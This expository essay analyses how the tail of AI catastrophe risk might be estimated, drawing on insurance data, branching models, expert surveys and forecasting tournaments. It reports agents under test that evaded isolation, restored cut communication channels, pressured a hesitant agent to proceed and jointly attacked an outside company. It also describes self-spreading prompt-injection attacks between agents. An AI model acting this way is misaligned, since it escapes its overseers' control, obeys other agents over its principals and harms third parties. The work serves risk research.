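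A milder version of this has happened. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, uses this as an example of how a change at one company can reach everyone who builds on its models. Three companies supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments. But each company runs several models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another company. Unlike a virus, a model that runs on its developer's own computers can also be withdrawn from everyone at once, but the developer can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its files.

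Malicious instructions can spread from agent to agent if they include a command to pass them on. According to Trout and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has persisted or caused a major loss. How far one could spread depends on how similar the agents are. Suppose an attacker takes over one agent and uses it to send an instruction to 20 others, and every agent that obeys sends it to 20 more. If the agents are all different and each has a 4 percent chance of obeying, each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others (R = 0.8), and the average outbreak reaches five agents, including the first. If the agents are all copies of one model, an instruction that works on one will probably work on the rest. The average R is still 0.8, but now 96 percent of instructions fail everywhere, while the other 4 percent have an R of 20 and can spread through the whole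 network.

Harm can also compound without an attacker. In early 2023, users prompted Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out in later conversations. This did little damage, but it was multiplicative because each bad conversation made the next more likely.

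### Agents that recruited other agents

A more serious case of agents influencing each other occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack, according to the report. The attack caused no known deaths.

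The 700 agents could have acted alike because they faced the same situation, or because they influenced each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has evidence of both. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed, so most of the agents involved probably had the same problem, a task they couldn't complete honestly. But OpenAI also lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real outside system, and it paused. Another agent then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone.

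So the incident was at least partly multiplicative, but we can't use it to estimate a reproduction number. More than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours of the first message, but later growth came partly from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended together, so we can learn little from the decline about how well people can stop such an attack. METR's data also missed a small part of the communication, and the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

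The death toll of an attack on computers depends on what those computers control, just as an earthquake's toll depends on the buildings. The number of AI agents involved therefore doesn't measure how deadly an attack is. A single agent with access to a chemical plant might kill people, even though an attack by 700 agents on a company that hosts datasets can do great damage without injuring anyone.

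### Looking for a tail in losses and errors

Insurers have better records of harm that reaches many computers at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 cyber incidents that each hit at least two organisations. They measured size by the number of victim organisations, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. A power law with a tail exponent of 0.74 is a plausible fit, and under it incidents ten times as large would be about 5.5 times rarer. (Like Clauset, they report the exponent for the density, 1.74.) A log-normal and a power law with a cut-off fit about as well, so we can't tell from these data which is right.

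Henderson and colleagues estimate that an incident 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would happen once every 206 years on average. The standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years, so it is very uncertain. They also estimate that incidents ten times as large as the biggest happen once every 28 years, although an earlier study's loss estimates suggest there have been nine since 1998. They reply that most of those losses came before 2005 and that victim counts translate only roughly into money. Their claims may also come from an unusually quiet five years.

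The most expensive incidents in these data weren't contagious, so a fat tail need not be a sign of contagion. In three of them, hackers attacked a widely used file-transfer program (MOVEit), a company that processes American medical payments (Change Healthcare) and a software supplier to car dealers (CDK Global). The fourth was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Each time, one supplier's failure reached its customers, and the customers didn't pass it on. The tail can be fat because a few suppliers have vastly more customers than the rest. AI models also come mostly from a few suppliers.

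There is less evidence about AI itself. Trout and colleagues compare an index of AI incidents, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, with an index of usage, which grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years, but Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are getting worse. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families had begun to file wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Trout and colleagues conclude that the distribution of losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody works to control the largest ones.

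These cases are weak evidence of a change in the tail, because the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the sample. If losses have a tail exponent of 1, four times as many incidents will typically produce a worst loss four times as large, even if the tail stays the same. The cases also all made the news, and several are claims that no court has decided. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and benefits if businesses worry about such losses. The concentration of suppliers is a stronger reason to expect very large losses. It could also connect the injuries in the wrongful-death suits. If one model's tendency to flatter users contributed to several deaths, those deaths would have a common cause, even though each person talked to the model in private.

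In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) studied single answers instead of incidents, putting 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight language models. Other models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention) in half-point steps. A stretched exponential (Weibull) distribution fits the scores best for 13 models, a power law with a cut-off for four, and an ordinary exponential for the other four. Neither a pure power law nor a log-normal fits best for any model.

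Wang's scores don't establish that AI errors are thin-tailed. They stop at 4, so they contain no information about the far tail, as Wang acknowledges. The tail also depends on how much harm an extra point represents, which nobody has measured. If each point meant ten times as much harm, much as each unit of magnitude multiplies an earthquake's energy, an exponential distribution of scores would imply a power law for harm. Its tail exponent would equal the slope he estimates for each model, typically about 1. If each point meant a hundred times as much harm, the exponent would be about 0.5.

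Wang's results are more useful as a warning about extrapolation. He planned to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The predictions came within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and were too low for the other 17. Two models can also make errors equally often but differ in how bad the errors are. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered about 59 percent of the questions wrong, but a larger share of DeepSeek's worse errors were near the top of the severity scale. If we only counted errors, we would rank the two as equally safe, just as counting epidemics would give a mild one the same weight as the Black Death.

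### Sudden damage past a threshold

A hazard could also be fat-tailed because a system behaves normally until some condition passes a threshold and then changes abruptly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models AI this way. A control parameter θ, which might stand for the computing power behind a system or the intensity of attacks on it, fluctuates at random. Damage is zero while θ stays below a threshold θ_c. Once θ passes θ_c, the system jumps to a new state and causes damage Y.

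The tail of Y depends on how damage varies just past the threshold. Suppose first that it is greatest there and falls with distance:

$$Y = K(\theta - \theta_c)^{-m}$$

where K and m are positive constants. Damage exceeds a large value y only if θ lands within a distance (K/y)^(1/m) above the threshold. If θ has a probability density f that is positive and roughly constant near θ_c, the chance of this is

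$$P(Y > y) \approx f(\theta_c)\left(\frac{K}{y}\right)^{1/m}$$

The damage follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1/m, even if θ follows a bell curve. But the model implies that a system just past the threshold does more damage than one far beyond it, which is an odd assumption about a dangerous AI.

Perrier's main example makes the tail thinner. It is a *fold*, a standard model of sudden change in which the new state grows with the square root of θ's distance past the threshold. If damage is proportional to that state, doubling the damage requires four times the distance. Suppose θ follows a bell curve centred on the threshold, and a certain amount of damage requires θ to be one standard deviation past it. The chance of that is about 1 in 6. Twice as much damage requires four standard deviations, which has a chance of about 1 in 32,000, so the tail of the damage is even thinner than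 the bell curve's. A sudden jump therefore doesn't give a hazard a fat tail by itself. The fold produces a fat tail only if θ already has one, and then damage has twice the tail exponent of θ.

The first version may still describe self-spreading attacks. In the branching model, an outbreak's average size is 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. If R varies between attacks and often comes close to 1, the average size follows the formula with m equal to 1 as R approaches the threshold from below. However, Perrier's paper offers a derivation but no data. It doesn't identify a measured control parameter or show that any AI system has such a threshold.

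### Slow adoption and working defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reject the idea that AI is an exceptional hazard. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, and familiar defences to keep working, especially those that protect likely targets instead of trying to make the AI model harmless.

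Their view of defences can be expressed with the earlier formula, α = s/r, where r is the rate at which harm grows and s is the rate at which something stops it. Suppose r and s are equal for some self-spreading attack, so α is 1 and one attack in 100 grows at least a hundredfold. If AI doubles the speed of the attack but not of the response, α falls to 0.5 and one attack in ten grows that much. If AI speeds up both equally, α stays at 1, so faster AI makes the tail fatter only if it speeds up attacks more than responses.

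Some evidence supports their view. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, and at first it restricted access so that defenders could fix the flaws. Henderson and colleagues point out that during the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that heard about the damage switched off their own computers before the attack could reach them. But adoption hasn't been slow by every measure, since business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025.

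The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to cut off the communication, and the agents had restored it by 8 July. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after it began. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible, so slow adoption by businesses could not have prevented the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI was running the tests with reduced safeguards, and that stronger safeguards of a familiar kind might have contained the agents. That is plausible, but safety would then depend on defences inside AI companies as well as on the speed of adoption.

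### Many small harms and no single large one

The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this idea, when applied to AI, the *decisive* hypothesis and proposes an *accumulative* one. In the second, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, security failures and economic disruption, weaken society over a long period, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

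An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a single large AI disaster. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 units. One shock, such as a recession or a blackout, arrives each year, and shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10. The yearly chance of collapse is then e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If harms from AI lower the limit by 2 units a year, the limit falls to 30 after 35 years, and the yearly chance of collapse rises to e⁻³, or about 1 in 20.

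In this example, AI causes only small harms, and the shocks are thin-tailed throughout. Someone who fitted a tail to the record of AI incidents would find nothing alarming, and after the collapse people might blame the blackout. The catastrophe principle doesn't apply, because it concerns sums of independent terms, and here the damage depends on the order of events. A shock of 40 units that would be harmless in the first year is fatal in the 35th. The process is still multiplicative in the sense used for classifying hazards, because harm already done makes further harm more likely, but this doesn't show up in the size of any one AI incident.

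For the same reason, the total number of harms matters more here than the number per use. If Trout and colleagues' index is roughly right, AI incidents quadrupled between 2023 and 2025 even though each use became safer. The lower risk per use would reassure someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but not someone worried about harms accumulating.

The weak point of the accumulative hypothesis is that societies repair themselves, through new laws, better security and habits of doubting what people read online. If the society in the example restored 2 units a year, its limit would stay at 100 and the small harms would never add up. Kasirzadeh compares accumulation to the build-up of greenhouse gases. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide every year, but there is no comparable measure of a society's resilience, so nobody knows whether AI is wearing it down faster than people restore it. Kasirzadeh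 also leaves the question of where the critical threshold lies to other work.

The two hypotheses call for different precautions. A way to shut down every copy of a dangerous model at once would limit a decisive disaster but do little about thousands of small harms from models that seem to work normally. Keeping those small harms from accumulating would require reducing them or repairing the damage faster, even though none of them alone looks like a catastrophe.

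## Placing AI among extreme risks without a death record

No AI system has killed anywhere near a million people. The lack of a death record is not evidence that the warnings are exaggerated, as some people believe. It also doesn't justify assuming a fat tail, as others do because a hazard without a record could have any tail.

Large numbers of people have used general-purpose chatbots for about four years. If disasters that kill a million people start at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of none in four years is e^(−4λ). This is below 5 percent only if λ is above 0.75, so four years without such a disaster is strong evidence only against rates higher than about one every 16 months. If the rate were one every 100 years, four years without a disaster would be only 4 percent less likely than if such disasters were impossible. These calculations also assume that the hazard has stayed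 the same since 2022, although today's systems can do far more.

The record contains no information about the tail of such disasters, because every exponent fits equally well when there are no events. Taleb calls the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record the *Lucretius problem*. Avoiding that mistake isn't enough to estimate how much worse things could get or how likely that is, so analysts have to borrow from similar hazards, write scenarios or ask experts.

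### Borrowing a tail from a similar hazard

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each of six AI risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and compares it with a historical precedent. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death.

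Past epidemics are most useful for estimating the death toll of a pandemic started with AI's help, because a virus spreads from person to person whether or not AI helped to make it. Under the tail distribution that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to 72 epidemics, an epidemic that has killed a million people has a 7.5 percent chance of killing 100 million. An engineered virus might be deadlier than those in the record, or might spread poorly because nobody could test it on a population. But we can't infer from past epidemics how often someone will use AI to release a pathogen, which is the part of the estimate that depends on AI.

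The answer also depends on which precedent an analyst picks. Comparing AI to electricity would lead an analyst to expect slow adoption and mostly unrelated accidents, while comparing it to epidemics would lead them to expect harm that multiplies. Each comparison fits some of AI's harms, so it makes sense to choose a precedent for each harm rather than for AI as a whole. Even Chin's categories may be too broad. He classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks together as linear, meaning they lack feedback and cascades. This fits a nerve agent, but a contagious virus kills mostly through feedback.

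### Separating the story from the estimate

American insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. A 2024 government survey of terrorism insurance required them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose making such estimates for AI repeatedly, with a strict division of labour.

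An agency writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have stopped it. Underwriters who didn't write the scenario then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency adds these figures to the estimates for events that have already occurred, publishes the result and writes another scenario. Separating the two jobs matters because a writer who spends weeks on a vivid disaster may come to think it likely. An underwriter can judge that it would be terrible but would almost never happen.

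The table uses three invented scenarios to show how the estimates combine.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware shuts down hospitals and power stations | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| An engineered virus spreads through one region | 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | 200 |
| An engineered virus spreads worldwide | 1 in 20,000 | 50 million | 2,500 |

The total is 2,720 expected deaths a year, and 92 percent of it comes from the worldwide epidemic, the scenario the underwriters have least experience with. If nobody had thought of that scenario, the total would be 220. If the underwriters overestimated its probability tenfold, the true total would be 470.

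The terrorism survey is only a partial precedent because it collected insurers' estimates of losses, not frequencies. Insurers can estimate losses from the buildings and workers in the affected area, but they have much less evidence for how often an unprecedented attack would occur. Adding detail to a scenario helps them estimate the damage but makes the scenario less probable. The chance of a caesium bomb on a particular corner on a particular morning is practically zero, so underwriters have to decide how many similar attacks the scenario represents. If two scenarios represent some of the same attacks, adding their frequencies counts those attacks twice.

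Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who ignores scenarios will underestimate the risk, but they measure the error against the scenario-based estimate. If the underwriters exaggerate, the analyst who ignores them could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that losses have a finite average and a moment-generating function, which the Cramér condition requires and subexponential losses lack. A cap on the death toll would satisfy both assumptions, but the average would then depend on the cap, as it does for epidemics.

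They also acknowledge that the model treats disasters as independent, whereas one successful attack may lead to several more. They note that writers tend to imagine disasters similar to those they have heard of, and will miss some possible disasters. Even so, the method produces a list of assumptions that other people can check, which a single overall probability doesn't.

### What 272 experts were asked

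In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 separate AI risks, whereas most expert surveys have treated AI as a single risk. They ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

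Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be by September 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
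| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching the catastrophic level if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both averages dropped to 12 percent, but no risk fell below 5 percent.

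These figures are hard to use in a ranking by death toll because the top level has no upper limit, so an epidemic that kills 2 million people counts the same as human extinction. Suppose every catastrophe the experts had in mind was a mass-death event. A 21 percent chance over five years is about 4.2 percent a year. The expected toll would then be 42,000 deaths a year if each event killed a million people, and about 340 million if each killed everyone.

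The true figure could also be far below 42,000, since a catastrophe on this scale needn't kill anyone. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage but killed fewer than 2,000 people. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left losses between the two figures without a level. The top level also includes the global collapse of democracy and the total loss of privacy. Experts who rated false information gave it a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe, and they may well have been thinking about elections rather than deaths.

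We also can't add up the 24 risks, because they overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If the risks mostly described the same disasters, it could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined chance.

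The averages also hide disagreement, which was greatest about the catastrophic level. An average of 12 percent could mean that everyone said 12, or that nine experts in ten said 5 percent and the rest said 75. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The study is better evidence that many specialists take mass harm seriously than of how often it will happen.

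### Different meanings of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament used a much higher threshold, counting an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, far below their own estimates.

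The two sets of figures are less inconsistent than they look. Suppose again that the 21 percent refers entirely to deaths, and that tolls above a million follow a power law. With a tail exponent of 0.62, as for past epidemics, 1.6 percent of those disasters would kill more than 800 million people, so the chance of a disaster that large would be about 0.33 percent. An exponent of 1.14 would lower that chance to 0.01 percent. Different definitions could therefore account for the whole gap, but this doesn't show that the two groups agree, because they answered different questions.

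The tournament, held before ChatGPT's release, also compared AI with other hazards, using the same threshold for each. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, while nuclear experts gave nuclear war 8 percent and biology experts gave engineered pandemics 3 percent. *Superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave about 2 percent for AI, 4 percent for nuclear war and 0.8 percent for engineered pandemics. AI therefore ranks above nuclear war in the specialists' forecasts but below it in the superforecasters'. Specialists may know more about their own hazard, but people who think a hazard is serious are also more likely to specialise in it.

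When the US Congress ordered an official assessment of global catastrophic risk, it defined the term without specifying a number of deaths. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the law defines it as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written in response, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and estimates likelihood and consequences only where feasible. RAND's researchers concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade, but this finding doesn't rank AI against the other hazards.

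The British register that ranks national emergencies uses "catastrophic" for far smaller events. In its 2023 edition, the top band for fatalities started at 1,000 deaths, while the threshold in the Delphi study was one million. The table compares the definitions.

| Source | What counts as catastrophic | Period | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | To September 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
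| Forecasting tournament | Over 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Forecasting tournament | Over 800 million deaths | To 2100 | About 2% to 12% |
| RAND | Serious harm to civilisation worldwide | Next decade | Part of a rising overall risk |
| UK register, 2023 | Over 1,000 deaths, for the fatality score | Five years, or two for attacks | Outside the matrix, as a chronic risk |

The risk of extinction needs to be estimated separately from the risk of a huge disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that such a disaster doesn't automatically lead to extinction, because people live in many places and some would adapt. They describe a chain of six steps, each of which needs separate evidence: a dangerous process has to affect the real world, spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop it, become a catastrophe for civilisation, prevent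 recovery and end in a permanent loss.

They don't put probabilities on the chain, but moderate disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about extinction. For example, if each step has a 50 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole chain has a 1.6 percent chance. At 80 percent per step, it has a 26 percent chance. One of their outcomes wouldn't appear in a ranking by deaths, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future while people remained alive and even prosperous.

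### AI as a cause of other catastrophes

Much of the harm that people fear from AI would come through pandemics and nuclear war, though most lists treat AI as a separate hazard. RAND's chapter on AI discusses nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, each of which overlaps with another hazard on its list of six.

AI could make engineered epidemics more frequent by teaching more people how to make biological weapons. Carpenter and colleagues cite an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, that few people who have this skill want to use it. Suppose that one person in 100,000 has the skill and one in a million has the desire. If the two are unrelated, a world of 8 billion people would contain an average of 0.08 people with both. If AI raised the share of people with the skill to one in 1,000, the average would be 8.

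Carpenter and colleagues also describe a RAND exercise in which researchers playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model. Plans made with the model were about as workable as those made without it. This is evidence against the argument as it applies to the models of that time, but the exercise dates from 2024 and current models are several generations newer. A plan on paper also doesn't show whether someone could carry it out in a laboratory.

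Besides making cyberattacks more frequent, AI could fatten their tail if it speeds up attacks more than defences. If the tail exponent fell from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, an attack would be 16 times as likely to grow a millionfold. But attacks that barely grow would be about as common as before, so the change would be hard to see in a short record.

A ranking can miscount epidemics that people start with the help of AI. Suppose the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 1 in 1,000 without AI and 1 in 500 with it. Listing the full 1 in 500 under both pandemics and AI counts the same deaths twice, while listing it only under pandemics hides the risk that AI adds. The British register had the second problem in 2023, when its matrix included pandemics and cyberattacks but left out AI, so readers couldn't see how much AI contributed to either.

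The best figure for AI is the difference it makes, which is 1 in 1,000 here. But adding such figures together can count the same deaths more than once. If an attacker needs both an AI model and a company that sells custom DNA, removing either would prevent the attack, so all the deaths count toward each. That works for valuing a safeguard on either one, but the total would be twice the real number of deaths. A ranking whose entries must sum to the total number of deaths should list each death under one hazard, as mortality tables do, and show AI's share in a separate column.

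AI can also make other hazards smaller. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* describes a study that compares AI with pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar flares. The study argues that AI is probably the most dangerous of the four and also the hardest to predict, but that it may help to prevent other catastrophes. (Being hard to predict is a reason for a wide range of estimates, and doesn't by itself put a hazard at the top.)

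AI could reduce the average number of pandemic deaths while making an extreme pandemic more likely. In the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Suppose that AI speeds up vaccines enough to cut every pandemic's death toll by 10 percent, saving an average of 250,000 lives a year. Suppose it also adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 100 million people on average, and that one in 20 of these pandemics kills more than a billion. The engineered pandemics add 100,000 expected deaths a year, so AI still saves an average of 150,000 lives a year overall, but it also adds a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than a billion people.

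The chance of a pandemic that kills more than a billion people still rises. If the simulated tail continues to fall with an exponent of about 2, that chance is roughly 1 in 21,000 a year without AI. Better vaccines would reduce it to 1 in 26,000, but the engineered pandemics would raise it to about 1 in 11,000. A single score for AI could not show both effects.

### A sample entry for AI

An honest entry keeps each estimate attached to its definition, as in this example.

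| Item | Entry | Source | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Faults shared by many users, attacks that spread, and help for people who start epidemics or wars | How the harms arise; the agents' attack on Hugging Face | Evidence on whether attacks die out without intervention |
| Range of tolls | One person to all of humanity | Wrongful-death claims; scenarios for extinction | A demonstrated limit on how far harm could spread |
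| Tail | Unknown; exponent of 0.5 to 0.9 for AI-aided epidemics if they resemble past ones | Cirillo and Taleb | Evidence that engineered viruses spread differently |
| Catastrophic harm by September 2030, including harm without deaths | 12% with precautions, 21.5% without, for dangerous capabilities | Saeri and colleagues | A repeat of the study that asks only about deaths |
| Over 800 million deaths by 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% | Forecasting tournament, 2022 | New forecasts that take account of current models |
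| Extinction by 2100 | About 0.4% (superforecasters) to 3% (AI experts) | Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Evidence on the separate steps towards extinction |
| Overlap | Engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, nuclear war | RAND; Saeri and colleagues | A rule that puts each death under one hazard |

The entry doesn't give a figure for expected deaths, but we can roughly calculate one for the very largest disasters from the tournament's estimates. A 0.01 percent chance over about eight years of an event that kills 800 million people means 10,000 expected deaths a year. A 0.35 percent chance over the same period of one that kills everybody means 3.5 million. AI could therefore rank below the viral haemorrhagic fevers, with their 26,000 expected deaths a year, or above respiratory pandemics, with 2.5 million. Even the higher estimate is well below the 19.8 million yearly deaths from cardiovascular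 disease. Including smaller AI disasters would raise both estimates.

The range is also wide for extreme tolls. The tournament's estimates imply that AI has between a 1 in 80,000 and a 1 in 2,300 chance each year of killing more than 800 million people. For natural respiratory pandemics, the simulations imply a chance of very roughly 1 in 13,000, if the probability of larger tolls keeps falling at the same rate. AI could therefore be anywhere from about one-sixth to six times as likely as a natural pandemic to kill that many people.

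Researchers could narrow this range with a better survey, without waiting for a disaster. They could ask the same experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI causes more than 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion deaths within a stated period, with a rule for counting engineered pandemics. Someone who answered 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3 percent would be implying a tail exponent of about 0.4, and others could ask why they think the tail is fatter than for past epidemics.
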